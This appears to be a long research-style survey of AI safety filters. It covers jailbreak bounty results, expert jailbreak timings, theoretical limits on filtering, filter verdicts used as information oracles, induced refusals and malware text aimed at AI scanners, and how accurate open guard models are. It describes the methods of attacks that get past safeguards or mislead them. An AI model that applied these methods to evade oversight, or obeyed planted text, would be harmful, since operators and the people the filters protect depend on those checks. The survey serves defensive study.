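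For their first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, according to the researchers' estimate from usage logs. No reported jailbreak produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, nobody got answers to more than six.

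The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing than running the model alone. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype, so they provide little direct evidence about the later version. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

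In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared a rebuilt version of the earlier design with three newer ones. They gave testers eight questions and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack obtained useful answers to more than five of the questions. An answer was useful if it scored at least half as many points as an unguarded model's answer on a list of key facts. Because some designs received more attacks than others, the researchers reported vulnerabilities relative to the number of attempts.

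| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

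Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design, shown in the bottom row, and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took one tester 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers had found four such attacks on the earlier design, after 27 hours on average.

The table probably overstates the difference between the newer designs. If the final design had been exactly as vulnerable as the single exchange classifier, testers would have found about 1.75 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. They found one, which is quite consistent with no improvement. The evidence for judging whole exchanges is stronger, because the three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier design's rate. But the researchers also changed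 some of the questions, the rewards and the guarded model, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

Whether a bounty finds a successful attack depends on who takes part as well as on the filter. No bounty participant found an attack that got the design in the third row to answer every question about as fully as an unguarded model would. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

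### What the protection costs

The headline refusal figure fell from 0.38% to 0.05% between the two papers, but most of that drop didn't come from the exchange classifier. The rebuilt version of the earlier design already refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The final design also refused slightly more than the two designs before it, although Cunningham and colleagues measured them over different periods. The two headline figures also measure slightly different things, since the first counts only added refusals and the second counts every flagged query.

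The compute figures are even easier to misread because they have different baselines. The original filter added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, while the newer figure of 3.5% is a share of the earlier filter's compute. If the rebuilt filter used as much compute relative to its model as the original did, the final design would add about 0.8% to the compute needed to run the model. This conversion is rough because the two papers used different models and software.

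Much of the saving comes from using the stronger classifier less often, though newer models and better software also helped. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier. The system then combines their scores, giving the probe's a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's a weight of 0.45.

Lower filter costs may also improve security indirectly. An operator who finds a filter expensive is likely to run a smaller one, which widens the mismatch between the filter and the model, or to leave some traffic unchecked. Neither paper measures this effect.

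### How long experts need

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so it records how much work they take. In its best-known comparison, testers sought help with biological misuse from two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Jailbreaking the older system took an expert ten minutes with a bypass that was already public, while the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

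That is a fortyfold increase, but only for two selected systems in one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, by the AISI researcher Xander Davies (2025), gives jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any bypass. One would expect a denylist to fail this way, since a filter trained on biological weapons gives no protection against requests it was never meant to recognise.

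More recent results for cybersecurity are similar. The Decoder reports that in 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

According to the security firm Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation for the later GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

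These hours probably understate how long an outsider would need. OpenAI has given UK AISI's testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off individual safeguards so that the testers could examine the others separately. AISI expects a novice to need far longer. Hours of expert labour may also become a less useful measure, because AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

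Safeguards can also be measured by how much money it takes to get past them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's, because AISI tested the model before launch and OpenAI had since acted on the attacks AISI reported.

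The strongest language-model filters seem to improve substantially on the Auditor. Stock and colleagues could automatically generate Auditor bypasses for most of their examples, and Google's engineers found one for every internal bug they examined. A filter that takes hours rather than minutes to bypass will deter many casual attackers. It will hinder an organised group much less, particularly because one person can find a universal jailbreak and others can reuse it until the company responds.

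### Two limits in theory

The test results don't show whether better engineering could eventually remove the remaining misses. Two theoretical papers argue that some will always remain, though each argument depends on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge what a text means rather than which words it contains. It begins with computer programs, which a model can both receive and write. By Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has some given property. Being harmful is such a property, so no filter can sort all programs into harmful and harmless without mistakes.

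The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real machines. They point to the long struggle to detect malicious software as a sign that the practical problem is also hard. Their argument rules out a filter that classifies every program correctly, but not one that classifies nearly all the programs people ask for correctly and blocks those it cannot classify.

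Their other result covers finite texts and filters that receive only the model's output. It assumes that the model can accurately disguise its answer in any reversible way the user requests. The filter isn't given the method for undoing the disguise, though the user may have it, and a disguised harmful answer still counts as harmful. Under these assumptions, a filter that never makes a mistake must allow either everything or nothing.

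The reason is that any text could disguise another. A recipe for leek soup could be a coded message if the sender and the reader had agreed on the code. But the proof covers every possible disguise, however unlikely, and a practical filter can also take likelihood into account. Soup recipes almost never hide a message, so an operator who can tolerate an occasional miss has no reason to block them.

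Glukhov and colleagues also state that this strict result does not cover filters that examine input and output together. An exchange classifier may receive the instructions that set up the disguise. It would still have difficulty judging programs, and it would not stop a user who collects harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them elsewhere. That user has to know how the pieces fit together, which a novice may not. The researchers recommend treating harmful output as a security problem and adding measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

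In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that use less computation than the model they guard. Their main theorem, which concerns input filters, assumes that some puzzles can't be solved in less than a set amount of time, even with many computers. Cryptographers commonly make this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

If such puzzles exist, one can build a language model that responds to certain harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. The theorem holds even if the filter's developers can experiment with the model as much as they like during training. It would apply, for instance, to a small external classifier that decides which prompts a stronger classifier checks, because the stronger one would never see the harmful prompts that the small one missed.

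Ball and colleagues restrict the theorem to filters weaker than the model because, in their view, an operator with an equally capable and trustworthy filter could use the filter's underlying model for the work instead. They also prove a version that covers much stronger filters, but it requires the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

The theorem shows that a model could defeat every weaker input filter, not that any existing model does. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived, but they argue that apparently artificial weaknesses have caused real losses before. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs running on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. The theft is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but a single example chosen afterwards doesn't show how often theoretical weaknesses become practical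 ones.

The main theorem does not apply to filters that check the output, since a harmful answer may be obvious even if the prompt was not. Ball and colleagues therefore prove separately that, for some models and some definitions of harm, no practical output filter can separate harmful answers from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. This result requires a kind of harm that is very hard to recognise from the text. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain customers. They agree that output filtering is easy when the harm is easy to recognise. Explicit instructions for making a weapon are usually much easier to recognise as harmful than such a plan.

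They conclude that filters without access to a model's internal workings cannot guarantee safety. A probe has some of that access and uses computation the model has already done, so the theorem about weaker input filters does not directly rule it out. Experiments are needed to show whether a probe can catch what an external filter would miss. The 1.4% miss rate for Anthropic's probe was measured on attacks people had already written, not on new attacks designed to get past that probe.

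## What a filter's verdicts reveal

Even a filter that never missed anything would give outsiders some information, because each block or answer shows whether the request broke the filter's rule. If that rule depends on something hidden, such as a list of names or another person's document, an outsider may be able to work out what is hidden by choosing requests carefully. The filter then acts as an oracle, as the XSS Auditor did when its blocks confirmed guesses about other sites' pages.

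### Leaks that filters cause and leaks they fail to stop

A filter causes a leak if someone who sees only whether it fired can learn something they could not have learned without it. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) calls this kind of leak a privacy side channel. If the leak would continue with the filter switched off, the filter didn't cause it.

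*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) shows that models can leak a secret even when they refuse to state it. The researchers gave eight commercial models a number and told them to keep it secret. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then sent ordinary requests that did not ask for the number, and trained a small language model to guess it from the replies. With two-digit numbers, the guesses were always right for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they were right 82% of the time for Opus, while two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable. These are the best results across all the requests and guessing methods tried. Open-ended requests revealed almost nothing.

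The leak probably happens because a model told to protect a number also avoids it in unrelated replies, which leaves a detectable gap. More emphatic instructions made the leak worse for Opus. The share of digits guessed correctly rose from 5% with a one-line instruction to 64% with a detailed policy, while random guessing would get 10%. An output filter that searched these replies for the secret would find nothing, because the secret isn't in them. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that output filters are not enough, though they did not test measures such as altering the replies or evening out their length.

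The wording of a refusal can also leak information. In an experiment reported in *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), models leaked a protected value in 52 of 895 trials, and 27 of those leaks were refusals that quoted the value. A filter that replaces the model's reply with a fixed message would remove the quotation, but the user would still know that something had triggered the filter.

### How much one verdict can reveal

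Information theory measures what an observer learns in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the observer expects the filter to fire with probability p, the average information in a verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance that the filter fires | Average information per verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.006 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
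| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit |

The first row uses the share of live traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers flagged, which was one exchange in 2,000. At that rate, a block gives an observer about 11 bits of information, while a pass, which the observer expected anyway, gives less than a thousandth of a bit. Someone watching ordinary traffic would need about 160 exchanges, on average, to gain one bit.

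An attacker can choose a request that seems equally likely to be blocked or answered, rather than sending ordinary traffic. The verdict then reveals one bit of information, the most any yes-or-no verdict can reveal. It may reveal less about a particular secret, because some of that information may be about something else.

How quickly an attacker can learn a secret from the filter's verdicts depends on how many possible values each request can test. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits. The attacker would need at most 14 verdicts to find the code if each one ruled out half of the remaining values, but about 5,000 on average if each request could test only one value.

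Many filters reveal more than a yes or no. If a filter's error message names one of four categories, the filter has five possible responses, including a pass, so a response can carry up to 2.3 bits of information. A score from 1 to 100 can carry up to 6.6 bits. A filter that checks an answer as the model writes it also reveals where it cut the answer off, which helps locate the words that triggered it.

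Bits measure the amount of information and not how sensitive it is. A single bit can settle whether somebody is pregnant.

### The filter's rules

The most common target is the filter itself. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* describes imitations of the filtering in ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The imitations matched the originals' rules more than 92% of the time, by the researchers' measure, and cost less than $85 in fees. However, the researchers had each system score the imitation's answers, so they received much more than a bare verdict. They also imitated whole systems, in which the filter's decisions are hard to separate from the model's own refusals.

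AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* gives better evidence of what a filter's verdicts alone can reveal. An automated search that learned only whether each prompt was blocked found universal jailbreaks for two deployed filters, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since introduced specific countermeasures.

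There is good public evidence that a filter's verdicts can expose its rules. Providers often publish the general categories they block, but an attacker can use the verdicts to learn more exactly where the boundary lies, and could then use that knowledge to get harmful answers.

### Names on a list

Some filters compare text with a fixed list. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever a certain man's name came up. They tried other names and soon found a few more that caused the same error. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The names caused no trouble when developers used OpenAI's models directly.

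At least two of the people on the list had a known grievance. An Australian mayor had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been imprisoned for bribery, and ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about an American law professor. Ars Technica inferred that complaints like these explained the list. But verdicts show only that a name is on a list, not why. The reporters tried the name of another man who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and it caused no error. A second law professor whose name did cause one said he had never asked for it, according to The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*

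OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the first name by mistake, and removed the block. It would not discuss individual cases, but told The New York Times that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. If that was the purpose, the filter partly defeated it, because each error message confirmed that a person was on the list and gave strangers a reason to speculate about why.

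This is clear public evidence that users of a deployed chatbot can discover entries on a hidden list by hand, without any special skill. The harm was modest because the list was short and much of the background was already in the news. Exposing a list of people who had reported abuse, for example, would be more harmful.

### Filters for memorised text

Some providers check a model's output against its training data. Language models memorise parts of the text they learn from and sometimes repeat them word for word, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, for example, has an optional filter that blocks suggestions if they match about 150 characters of public code.

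*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter version. Before the model adds each word fragment, the filter checks whether it would complete a sequence found in the training data, and if so, the model has to pick a different fragment. This stops all exact copying of the sequences on the filter's list, but models still produced near-copies with changed spelling, punctuation or spacing, sometimes without any prompting. In the worst case, counting close copies as well as exact ones doubled the number of memorised passages, although the researchers warn that their measure of closeness is rough.

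The filter simply failed to catch those near-copies. A year later, Debenedetti and colleagues showed that such a filter can also cause a leak itself. If it never lets the model repeat training text, then any passage the model produces was not in the training data, and a passage it clearly would have produced, but didn't, probably was. Both conclusions become more reliable as the filter gets stricter.

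Researchers tried this on Copilot, using several years of changes to a popular open-source project. With the filter on, Copilot could still reproduce every change made after October 2021, which suggests that GitHub had stopped collecting training data around then. The date matched the cut-off of other OpenAI models of the time. The test harmed nobody because the code was public, but it showed that a filter's verdicts could reveal something that the maker of a product with millions of users had not disclosed.

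In the other experiment, a simulation, Debenedetti and colleagues put a memorisation filter around GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models, and added to the filter's list 1,000 private keys of the kind used to log in to servers. The models had never been trained on these keys, so they could not have memorised them. The researchers recovered about 90% of the keys from the filter's reactions alone, with around 340,000 queries on average. This was feasible only because the filter reacted to short sequences, which let the researchers recover a key piece by piece instead of guessing it whole.

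Without the filter, these keys would have been safe. Privacy-protecting training methods would not have protected them while the filter was in use. Differential privacy, the strictest of these methods, limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. Its guarantee doesn't cover the filter, which checks the training data directly.

To save storage, Ippolito and colleagues limited the 2022 filter's list to sequences that occur more than once in the training data, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. This shrank the list from 40.5 to 1.6 gigabytes for an 800-gigabyte collection. It would also prevent the filter from revealing a private key that appears only once, because the key would not be on the list. But if the model had memorised the key anyway, the filter would not stop the model from outputting it.

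It is hard to say how many current products are exposed. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) says modern models likely have extra training or output filters against word-for-word copying, but providers rarely describe them. The public evidence is therefore limited to one date inferred from a real product and a convincing simulation of a much more serious leak.

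### Other people's requests

Some defences compare requests from different users, since an attacker can spread suspicious requests over many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues examined a published defence for image classifiers that stores a fingerprint of every image users submit and rejects new images that are too similar to an earlier one. An outsider can find out whether somebody else has submitted a picture just by submitting it too. In a test with 1,000 images that simulated users had submitted and 1,000 they had not, the rejections separated the two groups perfectly.

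A proposed method for detecting AI-written text has a similar problem. The provider saves everything its model writes and checks new texts against the archive, so anybody could use the detector to learn whether the model had written a particular text for someone else. The method's inventors acknowledge this.

A defence can avoid the leak by comparing each user's requests only with that user's earlier ones, but then it no longer catches an attacker who uses many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest rejecting a request only after a randomly chosen number of similar ones, a compromise they did not test. A single request from one person would then usually not be revealed.

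The experiment shows that the leak occurs in the defence it tested. That defence was not a chatbot filter, so for chatbots the danger to other users' requests has been argued but not demonstrated.

### Who the victim is

The XSS Auditor's victim was a third party, the site whose page the attacker was guessing at. An ordinary chatbot conversation has no such third party. The user writes the request and receives the verdict, and usually only the provider's rules are hidden. The comparison with the browser is therefore weak for most chats, and a provider could reasonably accept some leakage to block weapons advice.

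An AI filter resembles the XSS Auditor much more closely when the model's context contains both private data and a stranger's text. Suppose a letting agency has an assistant that reads tenants' files and answers emails, and a filter that blocks any reply containing a tenant's details. A stranger who writes in and gets no reply might conclude that the reply would have contained those details. The stranger would need some influence over what the assistant writes and a way to tell a blocked reply from a slow one. The filter's verdict would also have to depend on the private data, as it does by design when a filter compares replies with confidential records. The verdict of a classifier for weapons advice would hardly ever depend on that data, because a tenant's phone number doesn't affect the score.

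There is little direct evidence for this case. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) hid a code in the operator's instructions to 363 models and had an AI agent, guided by a researcher, try to extract it. They noticed that one model's reactions might serve as an oracle for the code, but they describe this as a single observed case, and it concerned the model's own behaviour rather than a filter's. The agent also persuaded 296 of the models to reveal the code outright. While this works so often, few attackers will need to study verdicts. Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of these instructions, which would protect the secrets from both attacks.

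### What defenders can do

Chrome's developers tried to hide the Auditor's blocks from the attacker's site but only partly succeeded, according to The Chromium Projects. A browser can at least hide a block from that site while showing it to the visitor. A chatbot provider usually can't separate the two, because the person probing the filter is the user. The letting agency could hide a block from strangers by sending them a standard acknowledgement, and still tell its own staff about it.

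Providers can still make their reactions more uniform by returning the same message after the same delay for every block, without a category or score. They can also withhold an answer until the filter has checked all of it, so that the stopping point reveals nothing. But honest users then wait longer and no longer learn what to change when a harmless request is blocked. Uniform messages also don't hide whether a request was blocked or answered, and AISI's search needed only that information.

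Rate limits can slow these searches, which require many queries. AISI used about 660,000 against Anthropic's filter and 800,000 against OpenAI's. At 1,000 requests a day, the smaller search would take one account almost two years. But a hundred accounts could finish it in a week, and many business customers need far more than 1,000 requests a day.

Limiting the number of blocks may be better. If the filter flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic, someone who sends 50 requests a day will trigger it about once every 40 days, while someone probing near its boundary will trigger it constantly. The limit would mainly burden biologists, security researchers and others whose legitimate work resembles what the filter looks for.

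Account monitoring applies the same idea over a longer period. AISI estimates that the computing for its two searches cost about $330 and $210, but it ran them on accounts exempt from bans. It expects that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned, so a real attacker would also have to keep finding new accounts. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will solve the problem and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many exchanges.

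Monitoring also reduces privacy, because the provider has to keep records of what people ask. Some innocent customers will lose their accounts. If the system compares users with one another and blocks matching requests at once, it could also recreate the leak that Debenedetti and colleagues found in the image defence. A provider can lower that risk by reviewing suspicious accounts later instead of reacting to each request, but some harmful answers will then reach users before anyone acts.

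## Filters triggered or misled by hostile content

A stranger can trigger the filter on someone else's account if the model reads text the stranger wrote. Account bans and limits on blocks would still treat the account holder as responsible.

Suppose a town council asks an AI assistant to summarise 300 public comments on a planning application, and one commenter has added a paragraph asking for help with a weapon. A safety filter that checks everything the model reads blocks the whole job. This is an induced false alarm. Outsiders once induced similar false alarms in the XSS Auditor to disable a site's scripts. Nothing forbidden gets through, but the council can't use its assistant. Security engineers call this a loss of availability, and they call an attack meant to cause it a denial of service.

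The attack is easier than prompt injection because the filter only has to classify the planted text as forbidden. Prompt injection works only if the model mistakes the text for an instruction and follows it. A filter with a wide safety margin, like the one on Claude Fable 5, is probably even easier to trigger.

A more accurate classifier may not help the council, because the paragraph does request weapons advice. The filter's error is treating that request as the council's own. A filter could be more lenient towards material that the user only wants examined, but attackers would then present their own requests as such material. More simply, the council could submit each comment separately, so that the filter blocks only one comment instead of all 300.

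### Anthropic's refusal test string

For a time, Anthropic's public developer documentation included a fixed string of characters that reliably made Claude refuse. Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's filters have been able to stop an answer partway through, and the developer's program must then handle both an unfinished answer and a code meaning "refusal". Anthropic published the string, on a page called *Handle streaming refusals*, so that developers could test this without writing a harmful prompt.

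Antivirus software has a similar tool, the EICAR test file. Antivirus programs flag this harmless file by agreement, so people can check that a scanner works without handling a real virus. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a post on a blog written by an AI agent, compares Anthropic's string to this file. According to the blog, somebody put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and every scheduled session that fetched the page then stopped. In this single case, which the blog itself reports, Claude's filter ended the whole task, whereas an antivirus program normally sets the test file aside and continues scanning.

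Nick Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists web forms, retrieved documents, error logs and group chats among the ways the string could reach a model. Some people used it without meaning to attack anyone. In *Blocking Claude*, the blogger aphyr described putting it on web pages to stop Claude from reading them, though in aphyr's tests it worked only in some places on a page.

A forced refusal can also help someone escape inspection. Olejnik gives the example of an automated review of design documents or source code, which can end before any of its checks run if the submitted material contains the string. Frichette similarly warned that a customer of a shared service could force refusals in their own sessions to avoid an automated compliance check.

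One copy of the string could block a conversation indefinitely. A chat program usually sends the model the earlier conversation with each new message, so the filter would detect the string again every time. Anthropic told developers that refusals would continue until they removed or changed the turn that caused the first one. If a program saved its conversations and resent them unchanged, its users would stay locked out until somebody intervened.

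Frichette advised developers to strip the string from incoming text, reset the conversation automatically after a refusal, keep less history and watch for sudden rises in refusals. At least one open-source assistant did strip out the string. Anthropic dropped the string from a later version of its documentation, *Streaming refusals*, and by May 2026 had changed its systems so that the string no longer worked.

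According to the current version of *Handle streaming refusals*, each refusal now comes with a category and an explanation, and developers can have a refused request retried on another Claude model. Anthropic also warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a developer who monitors only error rates will not notice a surge in refusals.

Frichette saw the problem as a risk in how developers used Claude, not a vulnerability in Claude. That seems a little generous to Anthropic. A test setting in the developer's request, outside the text that the model reads, would have served the same purpose without giving strangers a trigger. Retiring the string removed the easiest way to cause a refusal, but any text that the filter flags as harmful can still cause one, and developers still have to reset the conversation afterwards.

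### Malware that carries forbidden text

Criminals have already tried to trigger safety filters with ordinary forbidden text. Many software teams ask a language model to check a package of code for malware before they install it. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, June 2026) describes a version of the Shai-Hulud worm that opens with text about secret weapons. The computer ignores this text when it runs the program, but the text is meant to trigger an AI scanner's safety filter so that the scanner never reports the malicious code below it.

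Cohen, a researcher at the security firm JFrog, gave the file to several models. Every Claude setup he tried blocked the analysis. The Gemini chatbot identified the malware, but a filter blocked Gemini's response when a program called the model directly. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified both the malware and the planted text. In the blocked cases, the model had often started describing the suspicious code before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal.

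These results are fairly direct evidence that a filter can leave a system worse off than having no filter. The models could detect the malware, but the filter blocked their findings. However, Cohen tested only one file, and he expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters.

The harm depends on how the software around the model handles a refusal. If it treats a missing answer as "nothing found", the malware passes inspection. Cohen advises teams never to count a refusal as a pass and to send the file to other tools or a person instead. He also recommends treating the planted text as a warning sign, which is sensible because a legitimate package has little reason to include it. Conventional detection methods still work on such files, as Schneier (2026) notes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*.

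The technique has since appeared in an attack on a target in Ukraine. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports that UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia, put a decoy request for nuclear weapons advice in a script that installs further malware. The decoy's presence suggests that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system, but it is not evidence that the decoy defeated one.

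A broader survey suggests that such tricks are easy to add but unreliable. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examined 84 malware samples that contained text meant to influence AI analysis. Cisco's Talos security team collected the samples between January 2025 and July 2026. Some of this text tries to mislead the model instead of stopping it. The earliest example included a note claiming that the program only generated prime numbers, and at least four other groups or individuals later copied the note into their own scripts. The best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Talos's test runs. Attackers also have to leave the text readable, so defenders can search for it.

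Defenders may be able to use the same weakness. Euronews' *Could 'banned topics' be the secret to stopping AI hackers?* (2026) reports on the idea of stopping an AI system's cyberattack by raising a subject the system is not allowed to discuss.

### Triggers that look harmless

The malware authors used text that a person would also recognise as forbidden, but a trigger can look innocent. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Xiong and Mao found that a short inserted text could make Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of harmless requests. They called for evaluations to test guards against deliberate false alarms. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), Shi, Yin and colleagues made subtly altered images that caused guards for text and images to reject 78 to 84% of harmless requests, and called for guards that resist both bypasses and induced false alarms.

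Both main results depend on the attacker having a copy of the guard to experiment on. That is realistic for guards that anyone can download, but much less so for a company's private filter. The altered images also worked less than 4% of the time against guards other than the one they were made for. An operator who uses a popular open guard without changing it is therefore more exposed than one with a private guard.

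### Ten open guards on public and new prompts

Open guards also make many mistakes without such carefully made triggers. In November 2025, Young tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless. Most came from public collections, including known jailbreaks and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were written for the study, and many of these hid a harmful purpose behind a plausible professional or personal reason. A guard's accuracy is the share of prompts it sorted correctly.

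| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, all | Harmless prompts passed, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 44.8% | 89.8% |
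| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49.9% | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 97.3% |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | not given | not given | 4.5% | 99.4% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because almost two thirds of the prompts were harmful. A guard that blocked every prompt would have scored 64.7% overall, better than seven of the ten guards.

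The mix of prompts also exaggerates some of the drops between the two accuracy columns. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, but only 7% of the new ones were, so a guard that passes almost everything will score worse on the new prompts even if it catches the same share of harmful ones. This seems to explain the 26-point drop for LlamaGuard-3-8B. The published figures imply that it caught a similar share of the harmful prompts in both sets, about 21 or 22% of the public ones and between 19 and 27% of the new ones.

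The same calculation confirms a steep decline for Qwen3Guard, the guard with the highest overall accuracy. It caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29 to 36% of the new ones. Young suspects that some guards learned the style of public test prompts, or were trained on the prompts themselves, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The new prompts may simply have been harder. Some were also rather mild, such as a bereaved customer's plea for a late refund, and letting such a request through is arguably not a mistake.

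Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice where new attacks are likely, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But it blocked about a third of the harmless prompts, which would make it hard to use in an ordinary chatbot. Its score also stayed steady partly because it was mediocre on both sets.

The instructions given to a guard can also affect its accuracy. Young ran five of the guards with seven instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. An operator who writes new instructions for a guard may therefore get accuracy well above or below the published scores.

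Young tested only open guards, because commercial filters' terms of service restrict this kind of testing, and used only single messages in English. Because there were only 145 new prompts, each accuracy figure in that column has a margin of error of about eight points. The results are good evidence that a high score on public prompts can be misleading, but they don't show how often guards fail in real use.

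### Guards that answer instead of judging

Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B answered the request instead of judging it in more than a tenth of their responses. These answers were not always dangerous. Young's examples include a fake news article, but also a guard model playing a polite customer-service agent.

A guard can answer a request instead of classifying it because its developers usually start with a model trained to chat, which writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. They then train it on conversations followed by verdicts, so that "unsafe" becomes a very likely word after a harmful request. This further training doesn't remove the model's ability to answer. The guard also receives the request in the same stream of text as its instructions, and if the request is unlike the training examples, an answer may become more likely than a verdict. Young offers a similar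 explanation and suggests that guards trained only to classify might be less prone to the problem, but did not test either idea.

Operators can limit the damage by discarding any output except the labels "safe" and "unsafe". They can also compare only the probabilities that the guard assigns to those two words, so that it never generates an answer. In both designs, a misled guard cannot pass a harmful article on to the user or another program.

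*ChannelGuard* (2026) makes this argument mathematically for a filter placed between cooperating AI agents. The filter compares each sentence with a fixed list of 20 attack phrases and returns one of three decisions. A single decision can therefore carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information about the text, however long the text is, which is far too little to pass a set of instructions to the next agent.

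A guard limited to two fixed labels can still choose the wrong one. An attacker who can change "safe" to "unsafe" can block somebody's work, and one who can do the reverse can get harmful content through. Forcing a choice between two words may also hide a problem, because an operator who sees a long reply at least knows that something has gone wrong. It would be sensible to record cases where the guard gave both labels a low probability.

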